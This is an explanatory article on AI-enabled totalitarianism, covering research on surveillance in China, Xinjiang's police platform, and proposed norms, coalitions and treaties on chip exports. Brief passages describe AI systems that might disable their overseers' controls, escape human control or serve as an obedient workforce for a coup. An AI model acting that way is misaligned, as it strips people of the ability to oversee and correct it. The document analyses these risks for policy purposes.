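# International norms against AI-enabled totalitarianism and controls on technology transfer to rival states

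## What is AI-enabled totalitarianism, and what would a norm against it be?

AI-enabled totalitarianism is rule in which a government uses artificial intelligence to watch, persuade and coerce a whole population so thoroughly that the government becomes very hard to remove. No government has reached that point. People who fear that one eventually will have proposed two kinds of international measure. States could agree that certain uses of AI against a population are unacceptable. Democracies could also refuse to sell advanced chips, the machines that make them, and the most capable AI models to states that might use them in those ways.

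In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argues for controls on technology transfer to rival states and for "a robust norm against AI-enabled totalitarianism and all its tools and instruments". Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and he has a commercial interest here, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. His essay is still a useful place to start because it sets out the danger and the remedies together.

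### Authoritarian and totalitarian rule

Most dictatorships are not totalitarian. *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, by Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan, distinguishes authoritarian from totalitarian regimes by their pluralism, ideology, mobilisation and leadership. An authoritarian regime leaves some room for groups it does not control, such as private firms, religious bodies and sometimes a tame opposition. It has no elaborate ideology and does little to mobilise the public. The limits on its leaders' power are vaguely defined but fairly predictable. A totalitarian regime has destroyed almost all independent organisation. It promotes a utopia it claims can be reached and requires people to join official organisations, and its leader rules so unpredictably that even the elite is unsafe.

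Totalitarian rule in this strict sense is rare. Of 125 countries that were not steady democracies between 1978 and 1987, Linz and Stepan found only nine that had the worst possible score for political rights and civil liberties every year.

In 1956 Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski listed six features of totalitarian dictatorship: an ideology, a single party, a terroristic police, a monopoly of communications, a monopoly of weapons and a centrally directed economy. They pointed out that four of the six had a technological side. Brooker's *Non-Democratic Regimes* sets out their theory and describes the problems that the term "totalitarianism" soon faced. Nearly a dozen theorists coined their own definitions, politicians used the term to attack communism, and some scholars wanted to drop it.

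AI-enabled totalitarianism fits the old definition imperfectly. Earlier totalitarian regimes used youth leagues and mass rallies to mobilize their subjects. A government that ran largely on machines could leave its subjects passive, even comfortable, and still be impossible to remove. Both kinds of regime reach into every life and leave no independent base for resistance, so the definition used here rests on those two features and does not require a utopian goal.

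Other writers prefer the broader term "AI-enabled authoritarianism". Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, apply it to uses of machine learning that erode basic rights under any kind of government. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, likewise treat authoritarianism as a set of practices, and trace six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. This choice matters a good deal for drafting a norm, because a rule against a type of regime would require some governments to change their political system, while any government can adopt or give up a specific practice.

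### Why rulers have needed other people

The central fear concerns obedience, and the argument behind it predates modern AI. Arendt (1969) argued in *On Violence* that even a tyrant who rules against everyone needs helpers to carry out violence. She observed that governments have always outgunned their subjects by so much that better weapons hardly change the odds. That superiority lasts only while soldiers and police are willing to use the weapons. Once they are not, the arms may change hands within hours, as they did in the Hungarian revolution.

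The one exception Arendt allowed was "robot soldiers," which would eliminate the human factor and could let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. Roger Berkowitz discussed this passage in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013).

Security forces have refused such orders before. During the campaign that ousted Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, police ignored radio orders to shoot at protesters marching on Belgrade, according to Dawson College's *Changing Sides Doesn't Always Make for Transformation* (2017). In the Philippines, pilots refused to fire on the crowds that brought down Ferdinand Marcos.

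Refusals to carry out repression can also fail to stop it. On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, was ordered to send about 15,000 troops into Beijing. According to the trial transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu explained that good and bad people were mixed together in the crowds, and confirmed that he had warned that the task might make one "a sinner of history". He refused to take part himself but passed the order on, and in June soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed protesters in and around Tiananmen Square.

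Dictators' dependence on the army acted as a check on them in about half of the 40 crises that Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) collected in *Mass Protests and the Military*. In these crises, which took place between 1946 and 2014, largely peaceful protest had grown beyond what the police could contain, and the dictator needed the army. The army used large-scale violence in 19 of them, declined to do so or sided with the protesters in 15, and staged a coup in six. The ruler was gone within a year in 13 of those 15 cases and after all six coups.

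The ruler was also gone within a year in 12 of the 19 cases where the army did attack, most often because of pressure from inside the regime's coalition. So soldiers' refusal to shoot is an unreliable safeguard, but party colleagues, ministers and other officers can also withdraw their support. They are arguably the greater danger to a dictator. Croissant and colleagues report that, of the autocrats who fell between 1950 and 2012, nonviolent mass protest removed only 7 percent, while coups by soldiers or other insiders removed a third.

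AI could weaken this arrangement by doing these people's work. Amodei argues that autocracies today can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and that AI-enabled autocracies would have no such limit. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a ruler has to earn and keep a human official's loyalty, whereas developers could build an AI workforce that obeys one person. It adds that strikes and civil disobedience lose their force once machines can keep the state and the economy running. The ruler could then replace even loyal supporters, which would remove the kind of insiders who brought down many of the dictators in the 40 crises.

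*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument to state revenue. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens' taxes, so their citizens have less influence over them. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI-run industry would be in a similar position. Citizens would lose further influence if machines replaced soldiers, because a government cannot safely do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits its soldiers.

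The helpers may not vanish altogether. Forethought assumes that AI will surpass top human experts in the skills needed to seize power and that robots will be able to fully replace soldiers. It also assumes that AI systems will be loyal to the leader, although it expects pressure to make them follow the law. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether military AI could leave room for something like human disobedience. A weapon that refused unlawful orders would restore part of the check that human soldiers provided, though whoever trained it would decide which orders it refused.

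People must still build, program and maintain the machines. Berkowitz grants this, but thinks a programmer or an electrician can justify that job far more easily than a secret policeman can justify his. That seems right, and it suggests that the loss is a matter of degree, since a regime would still need people, but fewer of them, and each would be further from the act of repression. The loss can also begin before there are robot armies, because listening to calls, reading mail and keeping files are desk work, and AI already reduces the labour that surveillance needs.

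### The four tools

Amodei names four uses of AI that could create or entrench such a regime. They differ a lot in how far they have got.

*Autonomous weapons* are weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Amodei imagines swarms of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army abroad and follow every citizen at home. The nearest case is the war in Ukraine, where drones have become central to the fighting, though Amodei did not consider them fully autonomous when he wrote. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has described semi-autonomous police robots in China that patrol public places and scan faces for wanted people.

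*Surveillance* has the clearest precedent. The authorities in the Chinese region of Xinjiang run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Barez and colleagues describe how it combines data from cameras, WiFi and police checkpoints and flags people as risky based on their behaviour, before they have done anything wrong. More capable AI would also interpret what people say. Amodei gives the example of a model that reads billions of conversations and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so outright.

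The evidence is thinner for *propaganda*. Amodei expects that an AI companion that had known someone for years could shape their opinions far more effectively than any video feed. His present-day example is TikTok, but he says only that China's government "is believed" to use the app's algorithm for propaganda. The evidence for AI-enabled censorship is stronger. Barez and colleagues report that state-backed groups in Russia use automated monitoring to find and suppress opposition posts, often within minutes. But suppressing posts doesn't show that AI can change people's opinions, and AI that can persuade most of a population to adopt an ideology is still a forecast.

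The fourth and most speculative tool is *strategic advice*. Amodei calls it a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman. This AI would plan diplomacy, war and economic policy better than any human adviser and work out how to combine the other three tools. He names no government that has one. Forethought describes a hypothetical head of state who asks an AI which systems to place in the armed forces so that those systems will help with a coup.

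All of this technology is dual-use, with both civilian uses and military or repressive ones. Drones that could police a city, for example, are also used to defend Ukraine. Amodei therefore treats mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home as illegitimate for any government, but the other two as tools that democracies may need under strict safeguards. This makes a prohibition much easier to write for surveillance and propaganda than for the other two.

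### Norms, treaties and controls

A *norm* is a shared standard of proper conduct for states, whether or not it is written into a treaty. States often break norms, but a norm exists as long as they generally expect one another to follow it and treat a breach as needing an excuse. A *taboo* is a norm so strong that governments hardly consider breaking it. The usual example is the taboo against using nuclear weapons. No state has used them in war since 1945, although the nuclear powers have never joined a treaty that bans their use outright.

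A *treaty* is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. It can create a norm or record one that states already follow. It may also provide for *verification*, the means by which parties check each other's compliance. Where checking is not enough, states can use *linkage*, which ties compliance on one matter to rewards or penalties on another, such as trade.

A *supplier regime* is a group of exporting states that agree to withhold the same goods from the same buyers, so that no member profits from another's restraint. The buyers do not have to agree. One example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear material and equipment.

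These instruments serve two kinds of rule. A *conduct rule*, such as a ban on mass domestic surveillance, governs what a state may do with AI. A *transfer control* governs what companies and governments may sell, send or make available to another state or its companies. Its main instrument is the *export licence*, the government permission a seller needs before a controlled item may leave the country or pass from one foreign owner to another.

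The way companies make AI determines what a transfer control can reach. Chip-making tools print and etch circuits onto silicon, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced printing machines. Chip factories, the leading ones in Taiwan, use these tools to produce specialised AI chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Operators install thousands of these chips in data centres to provide *compute*, the processing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models. The most capable models at any given time are called *frontier models*. Controls usually target chips because they are physical, hard to make and produced by few companies. A model, by contrast, is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, and a data centre can serve customers on another continent through *remote access*, the renting of its chips over a network. Amodei calls chips and chip-making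 tools the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI, and says China is several years behind the United States in producing the most advanced chips in quantity.

Conduct rules and transfer controls have opposite weaknesses. A conduct rule targets the harm directly and would also bind the states that write it, which matters because Sania and colleagues found the features that enable authoritarian practice in democracies as well as autocracies. But it needs the consent of the governments it targets, which would be giving up something that helps them stay in power. Exporting states can impose a transfer control immediately without that consent, but they rely on their own judgement of who is dangerous and treat the buyer as an adversary.

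Export controls can also make it harder to agree on a norm. A government that cannot buy chips because its rivals expect it to build a totalitarian state has little reason to negotiate with them about surveillance. If the exporters relax the controls to get it to sign an agreement, they will be selling it the chips before they know whether it will comply.

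## How much does AI strengthen repressive states?

Conduct rules and transfer controls are worth having only if AI gives repressive governments substantial power they would otherwise lack. The best evidence is about the facial recognition systems that local police in China bought in the 2010s. Those systems seem to make unrest less likely, though the size of the effect is uncertain. There is much less evidence about what language models add, and the idea that AI could make a dictatorship permanent is mostly conjecture.

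### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether Chinese police buy more facial recognition after unrest, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. They matched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. Police and other public security agencies signed 28,023 of the matching contracts. To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, which recorded 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands, such as calls for a change of leaders, and threats, such as threats of a boycott. The results looked similar for all three types.

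It is fairly clear that police buy more surveillance technology after unrest. Beraja and colleagues tracked purchases in each prefecture, the level of government below the province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies), police contracts for facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, and purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by more than 0.4. Buying had barely increased before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

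The second question is harder, because police buy these systems where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. When unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out in a particular place. They predicted unrest from 18 weather measures, and then checked whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. Leaving out the control variables, their model is:

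*Unrest = b₁ × AI + b₂ × Weather + b₃ × (Weather × AI)*

*AI* is the stock of police contracts up to the previous quarter, *Weather* is how favourable conditions are to unrest, and all variables are in standard deviations. The estimates are 0.92 for b₂ and −0.23 for b₃. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, one standard deviation of protest-friendly weather adds 0.92 standard deviations to unrest. Where the stock is one standard deviation above average, it adds 0.69, a quarter less. Buying AI and cameras together reduced the effect of the weather by more than half, while buying cameras alone did not reduce it.

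The estimate covers only one trigger of unrest, and others, such as unpaid wages, may work differently, so it doesn't show that facial recognition cut Chinese protest by a quarter. Police purchases, unlike the weather, are not close to random, so prefectures that bought a lot may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked some likely differences and found no similar effect from AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, or from a history of unrest. The main estimate is also imprecise, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size. The researchers warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

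*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer paper presented at a conference in August 2026, found a similar result with different data. It used 8.2 million street-view images to locate cameras and compared their locations with data on 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras by themselves reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and may have pushed some of it a street or two away. The paper's explanation is that cameras make people careful about where they stand, while facial recognition lets the police reach organisers before a protest grows. The city-level result is a correlation, but two teams have now found that cameras have little effect without the software.

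Surveillance also affects people who never protest. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) studied two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. They found that monitoring made people more compliant in everyday matters, but the effect faded as people got used to it and reassessed the risk of disobeying.

If AI makes rulers less dependent on human helpers, police staffing should change, and there are signs that it does. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. The state can also use the technology to monitor its own staff. Chinese cities employ grid workers to each watch over a group of households and settle disputes, but these workers have often neglected the job. Han Zhang, a sociologist, collected 51,611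 procurement contracts and found fewer protests in cities that monitored grid workers digitally, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). The workers carry phones that track their movements, and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. This makes it harder for them to shirk, but similar monitoring would not make soldiers obey an order to fire on a crowd.

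### Who buys the equipment

Police demand has helped build an export industry. Beraja and colleagues studied firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and they became three times as likely to start exporting.

A companion study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215. Among the world's hundred largest economies, mature democracies bought more than twice as much per country as weak democracies and autocracies, presumably because they are richer. But the average mature democracy made more deals with American sellers (2.4) than with Chinese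 ones (1.6), while the average weak democracy or autocracy made more with Chinese sellers (2.2) than with American ones (0.8). China's exports of other advanced technologies did not lean towards less democratic buyers in this way.

These buyers were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest at home. They did not buy more American surveillance AI in those years, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. This is decent evidence that some governments buy this technology to control their populations.

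It is much less clear whether surveillance AI works for these governments. Elections became less free and fair in countries that bought more of it from China during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the imports caused this. A government that is becoming more repressive may both buy surveillance AI and restrict elections. Their estimate for American exports to the same kinds of country is about as large, though less precise, so the decline may have little to do with where the equipment came from. They also counted announced deals, only about 5 percent of which had a known price, and the deals don't show whether the systems worked.

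Researchers disagree about how much the trade in surveillance technology matters. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, compares surveillance exports with protest in the recipient countries and argues that earlier research substantially overstates China's export of digital repression. The South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the Institute of Development Studies found African governments often use city surveillance systems sold for public safety against opponents and peaceful critics. These findings are compatible, because a government may misuse its cameras without becoming much better at preventing protest.

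A poorer state can put together a surveillance system from imported parts, as Myanmar did. In December 2020 the authorities switched on 335 cameras in the capital, Naypyidaw. According to Human Rights Watch, they used technology from the Chinese company Huawei to scan faces and number plates and alert police to people on a wanted list. An elected government had approved the project, and the army took it over in the coup of February 2021. The New York Times reported that the security forces also had Israeli-made drones, European devices for breaking into iPhones and American software for copying data from computers. None of this depended on the most advanced chips. The system presumably helped the army find people it already wanted, but it didn't prevent an armed uprising in which the army lost control of much of the country.

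### From Xinjiang's police platform to language models

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang is the best-documented attempt to watch a whole population and act on the results. Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officials used with it and took the code apart in 2019. The process worked roughly as follows:

1. Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones recorded where people went. Officials visited homes and typed in further details, from blood type to the colour of the family car.
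2. The platform linked these records to each person's identity number and looked for supposed warning signs. These included using too much electricity, avoiding the neighbours, and having certain apps such as WhatsApp.
3. When it found one, it sent a task to an official nearby, who questioned the person, often searched their phone and entered the answers.
4. Officials then decided what to do. They could close the case, restrict the person's movements or send them to a detention camp.

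Much of the analysis seems to have used simple "if this, then that" rules, with little that engineers would now call AI. The platform also needed a very large staff. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese policy in Xinjiang, counted about 90,000 advertisements for security jobs there in the year from August 2016. Xinjiang therefore suggests that a police state with plenty of staff can use data to direct them, but it is weak evidence that machines can replace them.

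Language models could take over more of the work of surveillance and policing. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, reports that police can use the latest models to search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person matching a description, such as someone in a green hoodie, and that the models can suggest where to send patrols. In March 2025 Lenovo introduced a city management system in which one AI agent coordinates others and can carry out decisions, and it chose the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang to use the system first. Weber imagines such a system identifying everyone at a protest, blocking their travel and messaging their friends to avoid them, but for now people still set the goals and approve the crucial decisions.

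Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, also describe the spread of newer models through China's system of repression. They wrote it for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that Australia's defence department partly funds. They cover the censorship of images as well as text, the use of AI by police, courts and prisons, and tools for analysing opinion in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, reported in October 2025 that it had banned a user apparently linked to a Chinese government body. The user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would warn of travel by Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. The request suggests more strongly that officials want such a system than that they have one. Nobody has yet measured the effect of language models on unrest in the way Beraja and colleagues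 did for facial recognition.

Human enforcers also remain important. Weber quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who credits the suppression of dissent in China to millions of informers more than to cameras or AI. Software can cancel a train ticket, but a person still has to make an arrest. China's patrol robots, including a humanoid one that police in Hangzhou introduced in 2025, are not allowed to arrest anyone.

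### The problem of false alarms

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) accept that AI is good at recognising a person the police already suspect, but they doubt that it can pick out unknown opponents from millions of ordinary people. Any system that scores people for risk needs a cut-off, and lowering it to catch more opponents also catches more innocent people.

Real opponents are hard to single out because they are rare. Suppose a city has a million people, and one in a thousand is a dissident. A classifier, a program that sorts people into categories, flags 99 percent of the dissidents (its sensitivity) and clears 99 percent of everyone else (its specificity).

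| | Number | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissidents | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Although the classifier is right 99 percent of the time, the police's list of 10,980 people would include about ten innocent people for every real dissident. Anastasopoulos and Lian use a rarer target, ten real threats in a million people, which gives about a thousand innocent people for each real threat.

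They conclude that better AI cannot solve this and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". A perfect one may be, but a police state doesn't need to be perfect. If the classifier cleared 99.99 percent of ordinary people, it would flag only about 100 of them, and nine in ten people on the list would be dissidents. Even the original list is useful, because it lets the police concentrate on about 1 percent of the city. Putting the people on that list through a second check that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes would leave 980 dissidents and 100 innocent people.

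Their argument about data is stronger. To build such a classifier, or even measure its accuracy, the police need to know who some of the secret dissidents are, but they have records of people they arrested, who are a different group. Frightened people use coded language, leave their phones at home and feign loyalty. Local officials hide incidents or exaggerate threats, depending on whether their superiors want stability or vigilance. A second check that relied on the same records would repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

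AI may reduce the part of this problem that comes from officials. Weber points out that officials' hopes of promotion don't distort camera footage, and that leaders in Beijing can increasingly see what is happening without waiting for reports to pass through layers of bureaucrats. But cameras record what people do in public, and a model that read everyone's private messages would get closer to what they think, at least until they realised and changed what they wrote.

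A government may also not care much about false arrests. Officials in southern Xinjiang sent 15,683 people to camps in one week of June 2017 after the platform flagged them, according to a leaked Chinese police bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The United Nations human rights office later concluded that the detentions there may amount to crimes against humanity. False arrests also don't necessarily weaken deterrence. In the example above, an ordinary person has a 1 percent chance of ending up on the list and a dissident has a 99 percent chance, so keeping quiet is still much safer even if most of the people detained are innocent.

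The political effect of errors in automated control depends largely on who suffers from them. In Xinjiang it was mainly Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, who had little influence over the government. China's pandemic health codes, which labelled people green, yellow or red and could confine them to their homes, affected everyone. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red in 2022 to stop them travelling to a protest. That November, demonstrations against the lockdowns broke out in several cities, and in December the government lifted most restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure of automated control. That seems only partly right, since many protesters would have been angry about the lockdowns even if every code had been correct. The police also detained some protesters afterwards.

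Crowds without an organiser seem to be a real weakness for repressive states. Weber recounts how tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling overnight to Kaifeng in 2024, mostly for fun. The authorities had watched the rides for weeks, but the scale still shocked them. In Iran, the government installed cameras to catch women breaking the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The government survived because it still had enough men willing to shoot protesters, and more than 30,000 people may have died.

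### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

Amodei's deeper worry is rule that nobody could overthrow or escape. The economist Bryan Caplan discussed a similar danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), before modern AI existed. He noted that Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, while the Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died and less committed leaders took over. A regime that solved the problem of succession and had no freer countries to compete with might last indefinitely. Caplan's personal guess was that there was about a 5 percent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He was thinking of technologies such as life extension and genetic screening for personality.

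AI would affect some of the ways dictatorships end more than others. The evidence is best for popular protest, which facial recognition already seems to make harder to organise. But large crowds still form under heavy surveillance, and Croissant and colleagues found that protest by itself removes few dictators. To eliminate the threat of protest completely, a ruler would need machines that could put down a crowd without soldiers, and no government has shown that it has them.

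Coups and defections by insiders are a bigger threat to most dictators. A ruler could use AI to watch generals and ministers as closely as Chinese cities watch grid workers, and plotters who cannot talk privately will struggle to organise. No study has tested this on senior officials. The system also creates a risk for the ruler, because somebody has to maintain it and control access to it. If a few machines did the work of an army, a plotter might need to capture only those machines. Weber adds that the AI itself might disable its overseers' controls in pursuit of its goals. AI could therefore make coups rarer but easier to complete once begun.

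Leaders would still die, and their successors might want something different. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the Soviet system and then loosened it. AI might help a regime spot future reformers before promoting them, but the data problem is worst here because ambitious officials have strong reasons to hide their doubts. A dictator could also leave behind AI systems built to enforce their wishes. These would be a far more serious obstacle to reform, but only if they kept enforcing those wishes for decades after the dictator could no longer correct them, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

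Weber thinks that if China's government failed to deliver prosperity, no number of robots and cameras could contain the unrest. This may be true of present-day China, where the economy still needs its workers, but it is harder to say of an economy that doesn't. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economic failure might matter less to a government that drew its income from machines.

Of the threats to a repressive regime, foreign pressure is the one that domestic use of AI does least to reduce. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany and, in 1979, the Khmer Rouge's rule in Cambodia. Freer countries also give a regime's subjects somewhere to flee and something to compare it with. A dictatorship could end all of this pressure only if it became much stronger than its rivals, or if they became dictatorships too. Caplan's and Amodei's arguments therefore both depend heavily on the balance of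 power between states.

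## What agreements and norms have been proposed?

An agreement to prevent AI-enabled totalitarianism could restrict what governments do to their own people, or it could be designed to stop the most repressive governments from becoming the most powerful. The main proposals come from researchers, campaigners and company executives, and no government has adopted any of them in full.

The proposals differ most on China's role. Amodei wants democracies to organise without China. He first proposed that they build a taboo and later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), that they form a formal coalition. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) also starts with the United States and its allies but leaves open whether China could join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led jointly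 by the United States and China. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) appeals to every government. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival states to restrain each other with threats, without a treaty.

| Proposal | Who must comply | What the rules forbid | What members gain | What violators face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | Democracies first, then all states | Mass surveillance and propaganda with powerful AI, and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons | Only the restraint of others | Condemnation, and perhaps prosecution |
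| Amodei, June 2026 | Democracies, then any state that meets their standards | AI-powered repression, and supplying chips to adversaries | Chips, chip-making tools, trade benefits, mutual defence | No stated penalty |
| O'Keefe | The US and its allies, then most willing states | Frontier AI that fails common safety standards, and helping outsiders to get high-risk AI | Access to models, technical help, cash | Expulsion, and loss of chips and models |
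| Hendrycks and colleagues | Nobody formally | Bids for AI dominance, and letting terrorists get dangerous AI | Protection from a rival's monopoly | Sabotage |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | All states and AI developers | Whatever governments agree is unacceptable | Protection from shared dangers | Penalties under national law |
| Scher and colleagues | The US, China and as many others as possible | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Supervised use of chips, security | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

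### Amodei's taboo

Amodei would start by refusing to sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centres. He compares selling them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He thinks China is still a few years from producing the best chips in quantity and that powerful AI will very likely arrive in that time, so the refusal matters most now. If the refusal put China further behind, companies in democracies could also use part of their lead to develop AI more carefully and still stay ahead.

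Democracies would also arm themselves with AI and help countries such as Ukraine and Taiwan defend themselves. In return, they would accept limits at home, avoiding any use that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". Those limits would set a precedent for an international taboo. Amodei admits that the political mood has turned against international norms. He does not say who would negotiate the taboo or how a government would prove it was complying.

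He gives a good reason for wanting a norm even if no country can conquer the others. Several powers with equally strong AI might deter one another from war while each used it to repress its own people, as the rival superstates repress theirs in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Those people would have no powerful AI of their own to resist with, so most people could still live under dictatorships even if a balance of power kept any one state from ruling the world.

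Amodei suggests treating the worst uses of powerful AI as crimes against humanity, including large-scale surveillance, mass propaganda, and some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons. Individual officials could then be prosecuted, whereas violating an ordinary norm only opens their government to criticism. But the legal definition requires an attack on a civilian population, and surveillance by itself might not qualify.

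The phrase "with powerful AI" also creates a gap. Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. The police platform in Xinjiang ran largely on simple rules, and Myanmar's army used ordinary face-scanning cameras, so his list of crimes, read literally, would cover neither. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, similarly complains that Amodei loses sight of the distinction between powerful AI and what Frazier calls "Boring AI". Frazier worries that lawmakers will regulate harmless products too heavily. A norm against repression instead risks being too narrow, since a government could do a great deal of harm with boring AI without breaking it. It would be better to define the offence by what the government does to people, whatever software it uses.

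Amodei also raises, without quite endorsing, the stronger thesis that autocracy may no longer be an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution. The comparison is weak because industry undermined feudalism by changing what rulers and landowners needed from other people, whereas Amodei argues that AI makes autocracy *more* workable by reducing the number of people a ruler needs. The thesis therefore works only as a moral claim that the possible harm is now too great to leave anyone with unchecked power.

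The stronger proposal would be a poor basis for negotiation, since no government will sign a treaty that declares it illegitimate. The milder proposal has some of the same problem, because Amodei also wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". China's leaders would find it hard to believe that a taboo proposed alongside that programme was only about surveillance.

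### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's June plan proposes a coalition whose members must reject AI-powered repression. Members would share chips and chip-making tools freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would use AI to help defend one another, and coordinate their safety rules, approval of new medicines and responses to unemployment. Each would need safeguards like those he proposes for the United States, such as a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world.

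This linkage improves on a taboo alone because a government gets something for complying. Amodei promises that every member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but he doesn't say who would decide that a member had, after joining, started spying on its whole population, or what the other members would do about it.

O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, had dealt with enforcement more fully two years earlier. He took inspiration from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to spread the civilian benefits of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. A central organisation would issue safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's inspectors would check for lapses. Members would also review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A member that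 broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and models. That penalty would be serious because, by O'Keefe's estimate, the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

He also saw that a country might take its share of the benefits and then defect. A supplier can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers within minutes, but it cannot easily get chips back from a data centre in another country. A coalition worried about defection would therefore do better to rent out access to AI than to share the hardware, which is what Amodei proposes.

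However, O'Keefe's penalties do not cover repression. His standards address global catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. He would leave models that lack the capabilities to cause such a catastrophe to each member's domestic policy, so a member could use one to monitor every citizen and remain in good standing.

Adding Amodei's ban to O'Keefe's penalties would work only if the other members were willing to expel an ally, and they could hardly expel the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Early candidates for membership would also include some undemocratic countries that already have large data centres. Amodei notes that companies from democracies often built these centres and that the host governments could seize them. Admitting such a country might give the coalition some influence over how its government uses AI, but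 it would also put more chips within that government's reach.

### Agreements that include China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in California, fear instead that AI much smarter than people at everything (*superintelligence*) would escape human control and could kill everyone. They argue that a coalition without China would not prevent this, because the danger is the same whichever country builds superintelligence. They estimated in November 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

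Their draft treaty measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations that it takes. The rules work like this:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
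- Parties prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to check.

The United States and China would form the treaty's initial executive council, and other powerful states might join later. Countries outside the treaty could not obtain advanced chips. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, the parties would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. This transfer control is much like Amodei's, except that China would help enforce it.

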